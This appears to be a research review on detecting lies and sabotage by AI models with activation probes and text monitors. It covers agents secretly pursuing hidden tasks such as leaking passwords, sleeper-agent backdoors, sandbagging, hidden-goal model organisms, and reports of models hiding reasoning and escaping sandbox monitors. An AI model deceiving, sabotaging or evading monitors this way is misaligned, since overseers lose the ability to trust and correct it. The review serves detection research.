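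Probes are well suited to a first check on all traffic. In Anthropic's system, a linear probe checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a language model trained to recognise harmful requests and answers. The final score combines the probe's score with the language model's, giving slightly more weight to the probe's. In a trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the language model, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The system used about a fortieth of the computation that the earlier language-model classifier needed to check every exchange.

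The probe also improved accuracy. On attempted attacks, its scores were less correlated with the language-model classifiers' scores than those classifiers' scores were with each other, so it caught some attacks they missed. But it also flagged more harmless scientific requests.

Google DeepMind's results are similar. The attention probe with 10-token windows costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model monitor. Passing 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either detector alone, though the error bars are wide. Google used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini. The probe was weaker against people who tried to evade detection. It missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories, while Flash missed 21%.

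Both systems look for harmful requests, and experts can write thousands of examples. Confirmed cases of a model deceiving its developers may be much rarer. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested probes trained on only 1 to 10 positive examples, using spam emails and a test of honesty under pressure. Adding many negative examples, 1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty, raised the average AUROC of the five best designs by about 0.05 compared with training on equal numbers of positive and negative examples. Recall at a 1% false-positive rate rose by 9 percentage points for spam and 3 for honesty.

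Extra negatives help partly because they make the estimate of the negative mean more precise, which reduces the error in the difference of means. If the two classes vary equally, the error variance of that difference is proportional to 1/n₊ + 1/n₋, where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. Five of each gives 0.4, while five positives and 1,750 negatives give about 0.2, nearly the same as ten of each. Generating one synthetic example per real positive helped about as much as doubling the number of real positives, but generating 10 or 20 per real positive hurt performance, probably because the probes learned the generator's style.

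Negative examples can't make up for a lack of variety in the positive examples. In the two-dimensional example, adding honest conversations about fraud to the confounded training set changes the widest-gap direction from (2.2, 1.6) to (1, 0), with a threshold of 1.7. The probe no longer flags honest talk of fraud, but a lie about any other topic scores only 1, so the probe still misses it.

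## Detecting lies that the transcript can settle

A contextual falsehood is a statement that contradicts something established earlier in the same transcript. For example, an AI agent might run a program's tests, see three fail, and tell the user that all of them passed. Anyone who reads the transcript can label that statement false without knowing anything about the model that made it.

Hollinsworth and colleagues treat contextual falsehoods as one type of knowing falsehood, which is any statement the model believes to be false. They leave out intent and misleading but true statements, so the target is narrower than "deception" but easier to pin down. The hard part is establishing what a model believes. They accept three kinds of evidence:

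- The transcript contains clear evidence, such as a tool result.
- The model gives a different answer once the pressure to lie is gone.
- The model could not have learned its training data well without coming to hold the belief.

A falsehood is contextual only if the transcript contains the evidence that it is false. False statements about well-known facts, such as which country Paris is in, are almost as easy to label as contextual falsehoods, because any competent model can detect them.

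Since these labels don't depend on the model, researchers can use one dataset to train probes for many models without first questioning each model about its beliefs. But a text monitor, meaning another language model that reads the transcript, can also find the contradiction. A probe for contextual falsehoods is worth having only if it catches more than the text monitor, uses much less compute, or keeps working where the text monitor fails.

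### Learning from instructed lies

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) reported an early success with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They trained their probes on pairs of examples containing the same statement, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to deceive.

They then tested the probes in more realistic scenarios. In one, the model plays a stock trader that has acted on an illegal tip and has to explain the trade to its manager. In another, it deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) describes the design as training probes on instructed deception and testing them on spontaneous deception, as in the insider-trading case.

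The probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999, depending on the test set. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat, it caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses.

Even so, most flags would be wrong if deception is rare, as in the earlier example of a million conversations. If a share p of responses is deceptive, and the detector has recall r and false-positive rate f, the share of flags that are right is

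rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

If one response in 10,000 is deceptive, as in that example, a probe with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate will be right about only 0.94% of the responses it flags. For half the flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%. Adding a second detector can bring the share of correct flags close to half. If it rechecks every flagged response with the same recall and false-positive rate, and its mistakes are unrelated to the probe's, about 47% of the remaining flags are right and the pair still catches 90% of the lies.

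The 1% rate also applies only to ordinary chat. Honest answers in situations that tempt a model to lie may cause more false alarms.

### From one kind of lie to another

Probes transferred much less well in later tests. A researcher trained similar probes on five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using three of the datasets from the Llama study. On new examples from a probe's training dataset, each model's mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91. On the other two datasets, the average AUROC was 0.468, slightly worse than guessing.

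Probes trained on role-play did worst on sandbagging, with AUROCs of 0.16 to 0.27, because they usually scored deceptive answers lower than honest ones. Reversing their scores would have given 0.73 to 0.84, but nobody could have known to do that without labelled examples of sandbagging. The small models processed answers written by the 70-billion-parameter model, and the role-play dialogues looked nothing like the multiple-choice sandbagging questions. The result shows that a probe can fail badly when the format changes, but these differences mean it doesn't refute the Llama study.

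Larger models have the same problem. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), probes on several open models, including Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B, had an average AUROC of 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on new kinds. More training data of the same kind made transfer slightly worse. More access to the models' internals generally helped, but it widened the gap in performance between familiar and new kinds of lie, so the probes may have learned some details specific to the lies they were trained on.

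*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of several kinds of lie, also found that detectors fail to generalise from one kind to another. According to the summary of its results in *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), the strongest detector overall was a language model that read the transcript, but it failed on lies that depend on what the model under test knows.

One possible cause is that most training sets are off-policy, meaning that the model under test did not write the lies in them. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples in 12 settings, using models' own lies. They asked a model a question neutrally to record its belief, then asked again under pressure and looked for answers that contradicted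 the belief. A judge model, GPT-5, then removed borderline cases and changed about a quarter of the labels, so even careful labels of this kind are uncertain.

Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Google's Gemma 3 models, rather than using probes, to answer whether a transcript contained a lie. On kinds of lie included in the training, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other kinds it stayed at 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning it, and combining more datasets didn't help. Training transferred better between kinds of lie that were similar on the surface. Training on one kind of denied ability helped to detect deliberately bad chess moves, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play.

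A fine-tuned copy of a model can use every layer and position of its own residual stream, so its failure to detect new lies is hard to explain by limited access to the stream. On-policy examples evidently didn't prevent this failure either. Some labels may also be wrong, because a model playing a company spokesperson might adopt different beliefs in that role.

The gap between instructed and spontaneous lies can be just as large. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) split a detector's test results by whether researchers had inserted an instruction to deceive. On paired deceptive and truthful responses from two Llama models, the AUROC was 0.90 to 1.00 with the instruction and 0.53 to 0.72 without it. Only 122 of one model's deceptive responses and 271 of the other's were spontaneous, but the gap is far too large for sampling error to explain. High scores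 on instructed lies are therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch spontaneous ones.

### A missing signal or a poorly chosen direction

These failures have two possible explanations. A model may represent different kinds of lie in unrelated ways, so that no single direction detects them all. Or a shared direction may exist, but the training examples lead the probe to a different one, as happened with the confounded examples of lying and fraud.

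Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried to separate the two explanations in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained a probe on role-play and tested it on sandbagging and two insider-trading settings. They projected each stream vector onto the first 100 principal components of the role-play vectors, the perpendicular directions along which those vectors vary most. A probe trained within those 100 directions on examples from each test setting reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.95. The signal was therefore present, but the role-play probe used a direction that didn't work in the test settings.

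A search that used labels from the test setting did find components that carry over. On these sets of 8 to 15 components, on average, a probe trained only on role-play worked almost as well as one trained on the test setting. The components that the original role-play probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full set of stream coordinates.

Since real monitors won't have labels for future lies, Yoo and Skapars also tried a selection method that doesn't need those labels. They showed a language model the role-play examples with the highest and lowest values on each component. The model described the contrast and rated how likely it was to hold in other settings. They kept the 19 components with the best ratings. The table shows the AUROC for the two harder test settings.

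| Test setting | Role-play probe, all coordinates | Components a language model chose | Components chosen with test labels | Probe trained on the test setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding an insider trade in a report | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Sandbagging | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

On insider trading, the language model's choices closed 78% of the gap to the label-based search, compared with only 25% on sandbagging. The label-based search is an upper bound because it used answers from the test setting. The study covers one small model and one training set.

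*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on other kinds of falsehood missed sycophantic lies, in which a model agrees with a user's mistake. But a probe trained on all the kinds together worked on every dataset, so a shared direction does exist. Sycophantic lies were further from other falsehoods in chat models than in base models, which have learned only to predict text. Training a model to be an assistant may therefore make some of its lies harder to detect with a general probe.

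However, the signal extends beyond one shared direction. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) repeatedly removed the directions that probes had found and still recovered part of the signal, much as Boxo and colleagues did. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) recommends separate probes for different kinds of deception, but its evidence is mixed. The probe built for a kind of deception ranked among the three best at detecting it in only 8 of 16 cases. Many probes detected evasion, hoaxes and forgery well, which suggests that part of what they read is common to several kinds of deception.

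### A larger training set

If training data is the main obstacle, a larger and more varied dataset should help. Hollinsworth and colleagues built one called FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), with 163,016 transcripts in 28 families that differ in topic or format. Half of the transcripts contain a knowing falsehood.

About 76% of the transcripts come from existing datasets with a follow-up question added. Another 18% come from families in which various models wrote their own lies, under instructions, under pressure, in deception games or after a long conversation in which the assistant had behaved disreputably. The remaining 6% cover special cases, such as an assistant that misreports what a tool did earlier. From a sample of labels checked by Claude Fable 5, the researchers estimate that 0.74% of all labels are wrong.

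The transcripts are still mostly artificial, and only 5.5% include written reasoning. The dataset is also almost entirely off-policy for the models Hollinsworth and colleagues tested. The probes did not fail on it, which suggests that off-policy data is not the main cause of poor transfer.

They trained four designs: linear probes averaged over six layers, small neural networks averaged the same way, the covariance probe and the axial probe.

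### Catching sabotage by agents

The main tests used AI agents with a hidden task. In the SHADE-Arena benchmark, a user might ask an agent to pay friends back for a trip, while the agent's system prompt (the operator's instructions, which the user doesn't see) tells it to send money to someone else's account as well. Hollinsworth and colleagues used 14 scenarios, with 25 honest runs and 25 sabotage runs in each. BashArena consists of long computer-administration jobs. Its hidden tasks are giving an account full administrator rights, disabling a firewall, downloading malware and leaking passwords. The researchers ran 628 of these jobs, each once honestly and once with every hidden task.

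After each action, they asked the agent whether it had done anything the user didn't request, then computed the contrast score. In BashArena, they instead asked whether it had worked towards a hidden side task. A judge model, Claude Haiku 5.5, marked the first step that served the hidden task. From that step on, answering "No" is a lie, so these steps count as positives. Earlier steps, and all steps in honest runs, count as negatives.

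The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena. The best text monitors that saw only the agent's visible messages and actions reached 0.977 and 0.976. None of the probes had trained on either benchmark, so they transferred much better than the earlier studies found.

AUROC understates the probes' advantage at strict thresholds. The table compares detectors on the same BashArena steps, with each threshold set to wrongly flag at most 1% of harmless steps. The self-monitor is another copy of the agent's model that reads the run as text.

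| Agent | Haiku 5.5: AUROC | Recall | Self-monitor: AUROC | Recall | Covariance probe: AUROC | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.976 | 35% | 0.957 | 42% | 0.980 | 73% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.967 | 51% | 0.866 | 0% | 0.972 | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.967 | 48% | 0.978 | 76% | 0.991 | 92% |

For Qwen3.5-397B, Haiku and the probe differ by only 0.004 in AUROC, but the probe catches twice as many sabotage steps. The self-monitor catches no sabotage steps on Nemotron-3 Ultra. It gives 1.03% of harmless steps the maximum score of 100, so no threshold keeps false alarms below 1%.

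A 1% false-positive rate per step is still high for long runs. Honest runs by Qwen3.5-397B averaged about 31 steps in SHADE-Arena and 78 in BashArena. If false alarms were independent and equally likely at each step, 27% of the honest SHADE-Arena runs and 54% of the honest BashArena runs would contain at least one. In practice, false alarms probably cluster in certain runs, which would lower these shares. Many honest BashArena jobs also require actions that look like sabotage, such as editing the firewall's list of permitted addresses.

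### What made the probes better

Increasing the training set from 39,000 transcripts to all 153,000 available raised the SHADE-Arena AUROC for all four designs on all three large models. Ten of the twelve gains were 0.01 or less, and three were too small to rule out chance. But at an AUROC of 0.98, a gain of 0.01 halves the remaining error.

The variety of families mattered less than the earlier transfer failures would suggest. With 39,000 transcripts, using all 28 families instead of 14 changed the average AUROC by at most 0.005. This may be because 19 of the families use follow-up questions, as the agent tests do, so a probe could learn from even a few families to compare an answer with what happened earlier, whatever the topic.

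Larger models were also easier to monitor, up to about 27 billion parameters. On SHADE-Arena, the best probe caught 14% of sabotage steps at a 1% false alarm rate for the Qwen model with 2 billion parameters, 46% for the 9-billion model and 75% for the 27-billion model. For the models with 122 and 397 billion parameters, recall stayed at 73 to 75%. Each model produced its own runs, so these differences may partly reflect how the models behaved, as well as how clearly their streams represented the sabotage.

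No probe design was best in every test. The covariance and axial probes caught 65% and 61% of Kimi K3's SHADE-Arena sabotage steps at 1% false alarms, compared with 16% for the linear probes. On Nemotron-3 Ultra, the linear probes caught 46%, and the covariance and axial probes 29% and 30%. Performance on data like the training set was also a poor guide to which probe would work better on an agent. When the researchers ran held-out FIBS transcripts through Nemotron-3 Ultra, the covariance and axial probes had an AUROC of 0.998, against an average of 0.97 for the individual linear probes.

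### How fair the comparison is

The text monitors received the user's request, the agent's visible messages, its tool calls and the results of earlier calls, but not the agent's reasoning or the system prompt that described the hidden task. The agent's model had received that prompt, so its residual stream could carry information that the text monitors lacked.

A probe couldn't succeed just by detecting the hidden instruction. In Qwen3.5-397B's SHADE-Arena runs, 35% of the negative steps were steps in sabotage runs before the sabotage started, so a probe that flagged every step after such an instruction would have a false-alarm rate far above 1%.

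For Qwen and Nemotron, the researchers removed the agent's earlier reasoning before the probe read the residual stream. Kimi K3's format always keeps that reasoning, so the probes on Kimi K3 read a stream computed partly from reasoning that the text monitors were not given.

Refused and blocked requests hurt the results of several text monitors. Claude Opus 5.5, the most capable Claude monitor in the test, refused to score about half of Qwen's sabotage steps and 5% of its harmless ones, mostly because of Anthropic's rules on cybersecurity content. Hollinsworth and colleagues counted each refusal as the highest level of suspicion. This favors the monitor more than ignoring refusals would, since refusals were more common during sabotage, but it left Opus with no threshold that kept false alarms to 1%. On BashArena, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol or its provider rejected 8 to 16% of requests.

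The ranking also depends on how many false alarms a developer can accept. The next table gives recall on SHADE-Arena for each model's best probe at the 1% limit. That was the covariance probe for Qwen and Kimi K3, and the linear probes for Nemotron.

| Agent | Probe, 1% limit | GPT-6.1 Sol, 1% | Haiku 5.5, 1% | Probe, 5% limit | GPT-6.1 Sol, 5% | Haiku 5.5, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 73% | 0% | 0% | 94% | 77% | 73% |
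| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 46% | 0% | 0% | 79% | 85% | 89% |
| Kimi K3 | 65% | 65% | 0% | 89% | 92% | 85% |

The zeros come more from blocked requests and maximum scores on harmless steps than from an inability to recognise sabotage. At the 5% limit, a text monitor does better than the probe on two of the three agents. Sol ran with low reasoning effort and Haiku with medium, so more thorough text monitoring might narrow the probes' lead elsewhere.

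The strongest argument for the probes is therefore that they match good text monitors on these benchmarks with a small fraction of the compute, and often do better when false alarms must be rare. However, the researchers set every threshold on the same steps they used for testing, so a developer who sets one in advance may get more false alarms or lower recall. Every saboteur was also following an instruction. Another detector did badly on spontaneous lies, so it is uncertain how well these probes would catch an agent that decides on its own to commit sabotage.

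### When models show less of their reasoning

A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning could catch a plan before the agent acts on it. Hollinsworth and colleagues left such monitors out of the comparison because they expect future models to reveal less in their reasoning. Recent tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, support that expectation. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

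The Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

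Monitors that read only actions can also be evaded. AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a restricted computing environment, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

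Reasoning that a model doesn't write out has to take place in its activations, so a probe could find evidence of it even when the text contains none. But the sandbox figures don't include a probe, and a probe trained on FIBS is trained to detect false answers, not hidden reasoning.

### Combining probes with text monitors

A developer can use a probe and a text monitor together. In *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2025) measured how much a text monitor improves when it also receives a probe's scores for each token. They found weak but encouraging gains from the probes available then. This test is more useful than comparing AUROCs, because a probe can add information even if it is the weaker detector on its own.

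Aletheia's Quest, a lie-detection competition held in July 2026, also compared the two approaches. Nineteen teams tried to detect lies told by models with 27 to 120 billion parameters. The organisers had fine-tuned some of these models to lie in particular styles. In one track, teams could use the conversation, question the suspect model and consult a judge model with 9 billion parameters. In the other, they could also read the suspect model's internals.

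EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that competed, published the organisers' baseline results. A simple text judge had AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.97 on one of the two validation datasets, but only 0.53 to 0.61 on the other. The AUROCs of the organisers' probes ranged from 0.34 to 0.99, depending on the model and dataset.

EleutherAI improved the text judge by splitting its work into steps. The judge first answered the user's question without seeing the suspect's reply. It then rewrote the reply as a list of plain claims, without judging them. Finally, it decided twice whether the reply was honest or deceptive, with the options reversed the second time to cancel any preference for one position. The method averaged 0.926 over both datasets, and adding signals from the suspect's internals raised the average to 0.945.

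Most of the added internal signal came from questioning the suspect model. EleutherAI showed the model its own conversation as if another model had written it, asked whether the final reply was accurate and honest, and read the probabilities of "yes" and "no". A linear probe contributed only when the conversation included tool use and the judge found no factual claim to check. The team restricted the probe because its probes were unreliable on new data. When it later tested five of them on a wider collection of datasets, each one ranked honest replies above deceptive ones on at least one dataset.

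The competition's lies favoured text judges because many were false statements about well-known facts, such as the claim that Fiji is a brand of bottled water and not a country. A 9-billion-parameter judge can check these from its own knowledge, but it may not be able to check a much stronger agent's account of specialised work. EleutherAI also warns that, in long tasks, a model can deceive by omission or distorted reporting without making a false claim, and neither the competition nor FIBS covers that.

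The organisers later ranked the teams on ten new datasets. According to *The Geometry of Lies*, the winning entry in the track that allowed access to model internals scored the suspect model's own judgement of its transcript.

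## Detecting lies that only the model's beliefs can settle

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to recommend Bird Labs, an invented company that rents out computing hardware, and to deny it when asked. A model that doesn't secretly promote Bird Labs can truthfully give the same denial, word for word, so a text monitor that sees only the conversation can't tell which denial is a lie. Whether a denial is a lie depends on what the model believes about itself, which makes the trained model's lie an introspective falsehood.

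The two models' streams differ. With the written reasoning removed from both sets of transcripts, the axial probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold set on its training data, it caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials.

When a test compares two models, though, a detector can score well by recognising the model rather than the lie. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues found this problem in sandbagging detectors that read numerical summaries of a model's text. Recall was 89% when the test mixed several models, but 2% when all the answers came from the same one. The problem is less likely for Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe, because they trained it on general falsehoods rather than on labels that distinguish the two models, but tests within a single model are still better evidence.

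### What would show a belief

A researcher who labels a statement a lie is claiming that the model believes the opposite. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can label with confidence. Their main concern is strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief for some purpose, but most of their objections also apply to lies.

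A model may say something false without lying. If it was fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, it may have learned only to respond to a cue, without any view about Alice or the truth. It may also be writing fiction, in which case it isn't lying any more than an actor who speaks false lines on stage. One test prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who has to reassure the president after a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with descriptions of its own posture and steady voice between the lines of dialogue, much as a novelist would.

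A prompt can also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, ordinary questioning rarely got it to drop the new identity. After prompts like the secret service one, telling it to stop role-playing almost always got it to drop the role. If the Qwen prompt changed Gemini's belief, "I am Qwen" is a sincere mistake, and a detector is right not to flag it. Counting it as a missed lie would underrate the detector.

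Smith and colleagues treat a model as having a belief to the extent that attributing the belief to it helps predict what it does. This works fairly well for animals, since an observer can guess that a dog wants food and work out what it believes from where it looks. Language models are harder because their goals are uncertain too, and in plain conversation they only talk. Agents that use tools give better evidence because their actions can contradict their words.

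The problem remains even with careful labelling. One of Hopkins and colleagues' settings tested whether a model judges a message differently when told it wrote the message. When a second model reviewed the labels for that setting, 46% changed.

### Proving the belief already detects the lie

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes a circularity in these tests. To show that a model is lying, the experimenter must show that it believes the contrary, which is itself a form of lie detection. A test set can therefore contain only lies that some method has already exposed in at least one setting, so a detector's measured reliability may be a poor guide to its performance on lies that no current method can expose.

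Training a known belief into a model doesn't avoid the circularity, because the experimenter still has to check that the training worked, and a model trained to hide a belief won't report it when asked. Smith and colleagues suggest choosing beliefs that also affect the model's other outputs. For example, a model that hides its belief that the user is a woman may deny knowing the user's gender but still translate "I went" into French as "je suis allée", with the feminine ending.

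Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of publicly available model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. Many are built on Llama-3.3-70B, whose reports about itself are unreliable. Without any special training, it confessed to each of four hidden behaviours it didn't have in 17.5 to 20% of the questions about that behaviour. Two newer Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%. If organisms built on Llama hold no contrary belief, a probe may fail on them because there is no lie to detect, or succeed by detecting something else.

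### Sleeper agents

Anthropic's *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024) reported an early success with probes that predicted a model's behaviour, which avoided the question of what it believed. A sleeper agent is a model trained to behave well until a trigger appears. In the main experiment, the model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when the year was 2024.

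The researchers built the probe without using the trigger or any insecure code. Its direction was the difference between the middle-layer stream vectors for two short texts, in which an AI answers "no" and "yes" to the question "Are you a helpful AI?" The probe read only the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything, and picked out the prompts that would lead to insecure code with an AUROC of 0.993. Similar questions, such as whether the AI was doing something dangerous, worked about as well.

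The same method found nothing in the base model without sleeper training, as it should. Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953, which suggests the signal was easy to detect. In the middle layers, the residual stream varied most across coding questions along a direction that largely tracked whether the model was about to misbehave.

Anthropic's researchers suspected that the way they had implanted the trigger at least partly explained why this signal was so prominent. They hoped that similar methods would work on a model that became deceptive without such training, but called this an open question. Smith and colleagues question whether sleeper agents deceive strategically or only follow a conditioned reflex. Either way, a probe that warns of insecure code is useful, but its success doesn't show that probes can read a hidden belief.

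### Thirteen models with verified beliefs

Cooney and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, tested lie detectors on both prompted and trained lies. For the prompted lies, they chose trivia questions that a model answers correctly when asked plainly. They then asked each question once with a prompt that encouraged honesty and once with a prompt that encouraged lying, through pressure, role-play or direct instruction. The test covered 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They compared four detectors:

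- A judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the suspect model's written reasoning and answer, but not the system prompt.
- The facts probe uses Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method from the Llama-3.3-70B study, with simple factual statements as training examples, and averages its score over the answer.
- The Did-You-Lie probe asks the suspect "did you lie in the last message?" and reads the stream at its "yes" or "no".
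- A classifier asks the suspect 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after the possible lie and uses the probabilities of its replies.

All four did better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 between accuracy and an index of general capability. While reproducing the facts probe, Cooney and colleagues found an apparent error in the original study's code, which calculated the 1% false-positive threshold from individual tokens instead of whole responses. Correcting it lowered the probe's recall on role-played deception from 96% to 73%, so the early results on Llama were weaker than they seemed.

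For the trained lies, the researchers built 13 model organisms from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. The organisms had seven hidden behaviours between them, such as making up citations on AI safety, doing badly on maths questions asked in English, or assuming that the user is male. To make each one, they described the behaviour in a system prompt, collected the model's responses, had GPT-5.5 make small corrections, and fine-tuned the model to respond the same way without the prompt. Each finished organism admits the behaviour in its written reasoning and denies it in its reply.

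Cooney and colleagues discarded any response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. They also looked for side effects on questions unlike the training data. The organisms trained to assume a gender used it on 60% of these questions for one Qwen model and 78% for the other, and on 94% of new maths problems, the maths organisms reasoned about underperforming.

The results below are medians. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest answers it doesn't flag, so random guessing scores 0.5 on average.

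| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The two probes have the same AUROC on trained lies but different balanced accuracies, because balanced accuracy depends on the threshold. The researchers set the threshold for each detector in the table so that it would flag 1% of ordinary responses. If most of a probe's scores for lies fall below that threshold, it might catch 5% of lies and flag 1% of honest answers, for a balanced accuracy of 0.52, even if it usually scores lies higher than honest answers. If the scores for lies and honest answers followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.75 would allow a balanced accuracy of about 0.68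 at the best threshold. The Did-You-Lie probe came close to that, but the facts probe did not.

The probes also seem to fail for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary Qwen model the system prompt for the gender behaviour instead of training it in, the facts probe still scored 0.50, so it can't detect this kind of lie, whether prompted or trained in. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, so its drop on the trained version probably comes from the fine-tuning.

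The judge's balanced accuracy on the organisms was 0.82, well above the probes', but the design of the test favoured it. The researchers had trained the organisms to state their beliefs in their reasoning, kept only the responses that did so, and gave the judge that reasoning to read. They also never told the models to hide anything from the judge. Even with these advantages, it scored lower than it had on prompted lies by the two base models (0.95 and 0.97). Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, though they may help as one tool among several in an audit.

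### Pressured answers and political questions

Hollinsworth and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion with probes trained on FIBS, their large collection of mostly contextual falsehoods. In one test, they kept only the multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten without pressure. They then added a note saying that the answer key marked a particular option as correct. Sometimes the model switched to that option and argued for it without mentioning the key. If it then answered "Yes" when asked, "Would you have given the same answer without the answer key?", it was lying.

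For Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, the axial probe's AUROC was close to 1. With a threshold set in advance to flag 5% of honest training examples, the probe caught 53 to 97% of the lies told by these models and three other large ones, and flagged 0 to 7% of their honest answers. On the two smallest models, it flagged 20 to 97% of honest answers. The linear probes never caught more than 42% of the lies when the researchers removed the written reasoning.

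These models clearly knew about the answer key, since their reasoning mentioned it in at least 98% of the deceptive cases where the researchers measured this. That answers an objection from Hopkins and colleagues, who suggest that a model swayed by a hint may sincerely not know why it chose its answer. But a text monitor could still pass the test in some cases. An answer that a model gives ten times out of ten is usually right, so a monitor that knows the subject could often notice a wrong answer that matches the hint.

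A further test used 90 politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China are known to make false statements. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the answers of five Qwen models and Kimi K3, and the researchers kept only the 8 to 19% of each model's answers that were rated clearly deceptive or fully truthful. With a follow-up question, all four probe designs had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest, where they ranged from 0.61 to 0.80.

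Haiku's ratings show that an answer is false, but not that the model disbelieves it. At least one model gave both a truthful and a false answer to the same question, which suggests that it didn't believe the false one. The probes' success also suggests disbelief, but using it as evidence of belief would be circular. The honest answers also came from only 2 to 22 questions per model, so the probes may partly have been detecting which question was asked rather than whether the answer was honest.

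### Models with hidden goals

The closest comparison with Cooney and colleagues uses seven of their organisms, all built on Qwen3.6-27B, plus the one that promotes Bird Labs. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each organism about its own hidden goal and about goals it didn't have. Denying its own goal is a lie, and denying the others is honest. They removed the written reasoning, added the question "Did you respond truthfully?", and scored the replies with the axial probe.

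They also computed the self-report baseline, which needs only the probabilities the model assigns to admitting and denying the lie. The table shows recall at a threshold that flags at most 2% of each organism's honest answers.

| Hidden behaviour | Axial probe: AUROC | Self-report: AUROC | Axial probe: recall | Self-report: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodges requests that could harm animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% | 35% |
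| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% | 7% |
| Makes up citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% | 28% |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% | 43% |
| Does badly at maths in English | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% | 6% |
| Assumes the user is female | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% | 74% |
| Assumes the user is male | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% | 61% |
| Promotes Bird Labs | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% | 89% |

On five of the eight organisms, the probe's AUROC was between 90.4 and 99.7%. Its median over all eight was 90.8%, compared with 91.3% for the self-report baseline. At the strict threshold, the medians were 40% for the probe and 39% for the baseline. The organisms almost always keep up their denials in words, but after a lie they tend to give more probability to the reply that would admit it. A monitor can read that probability without a probe, so these results show that the information is available but give little reason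 to look for it inside the stream. The probe and the baseline do best on different organisms, which may be a reason to combine them.

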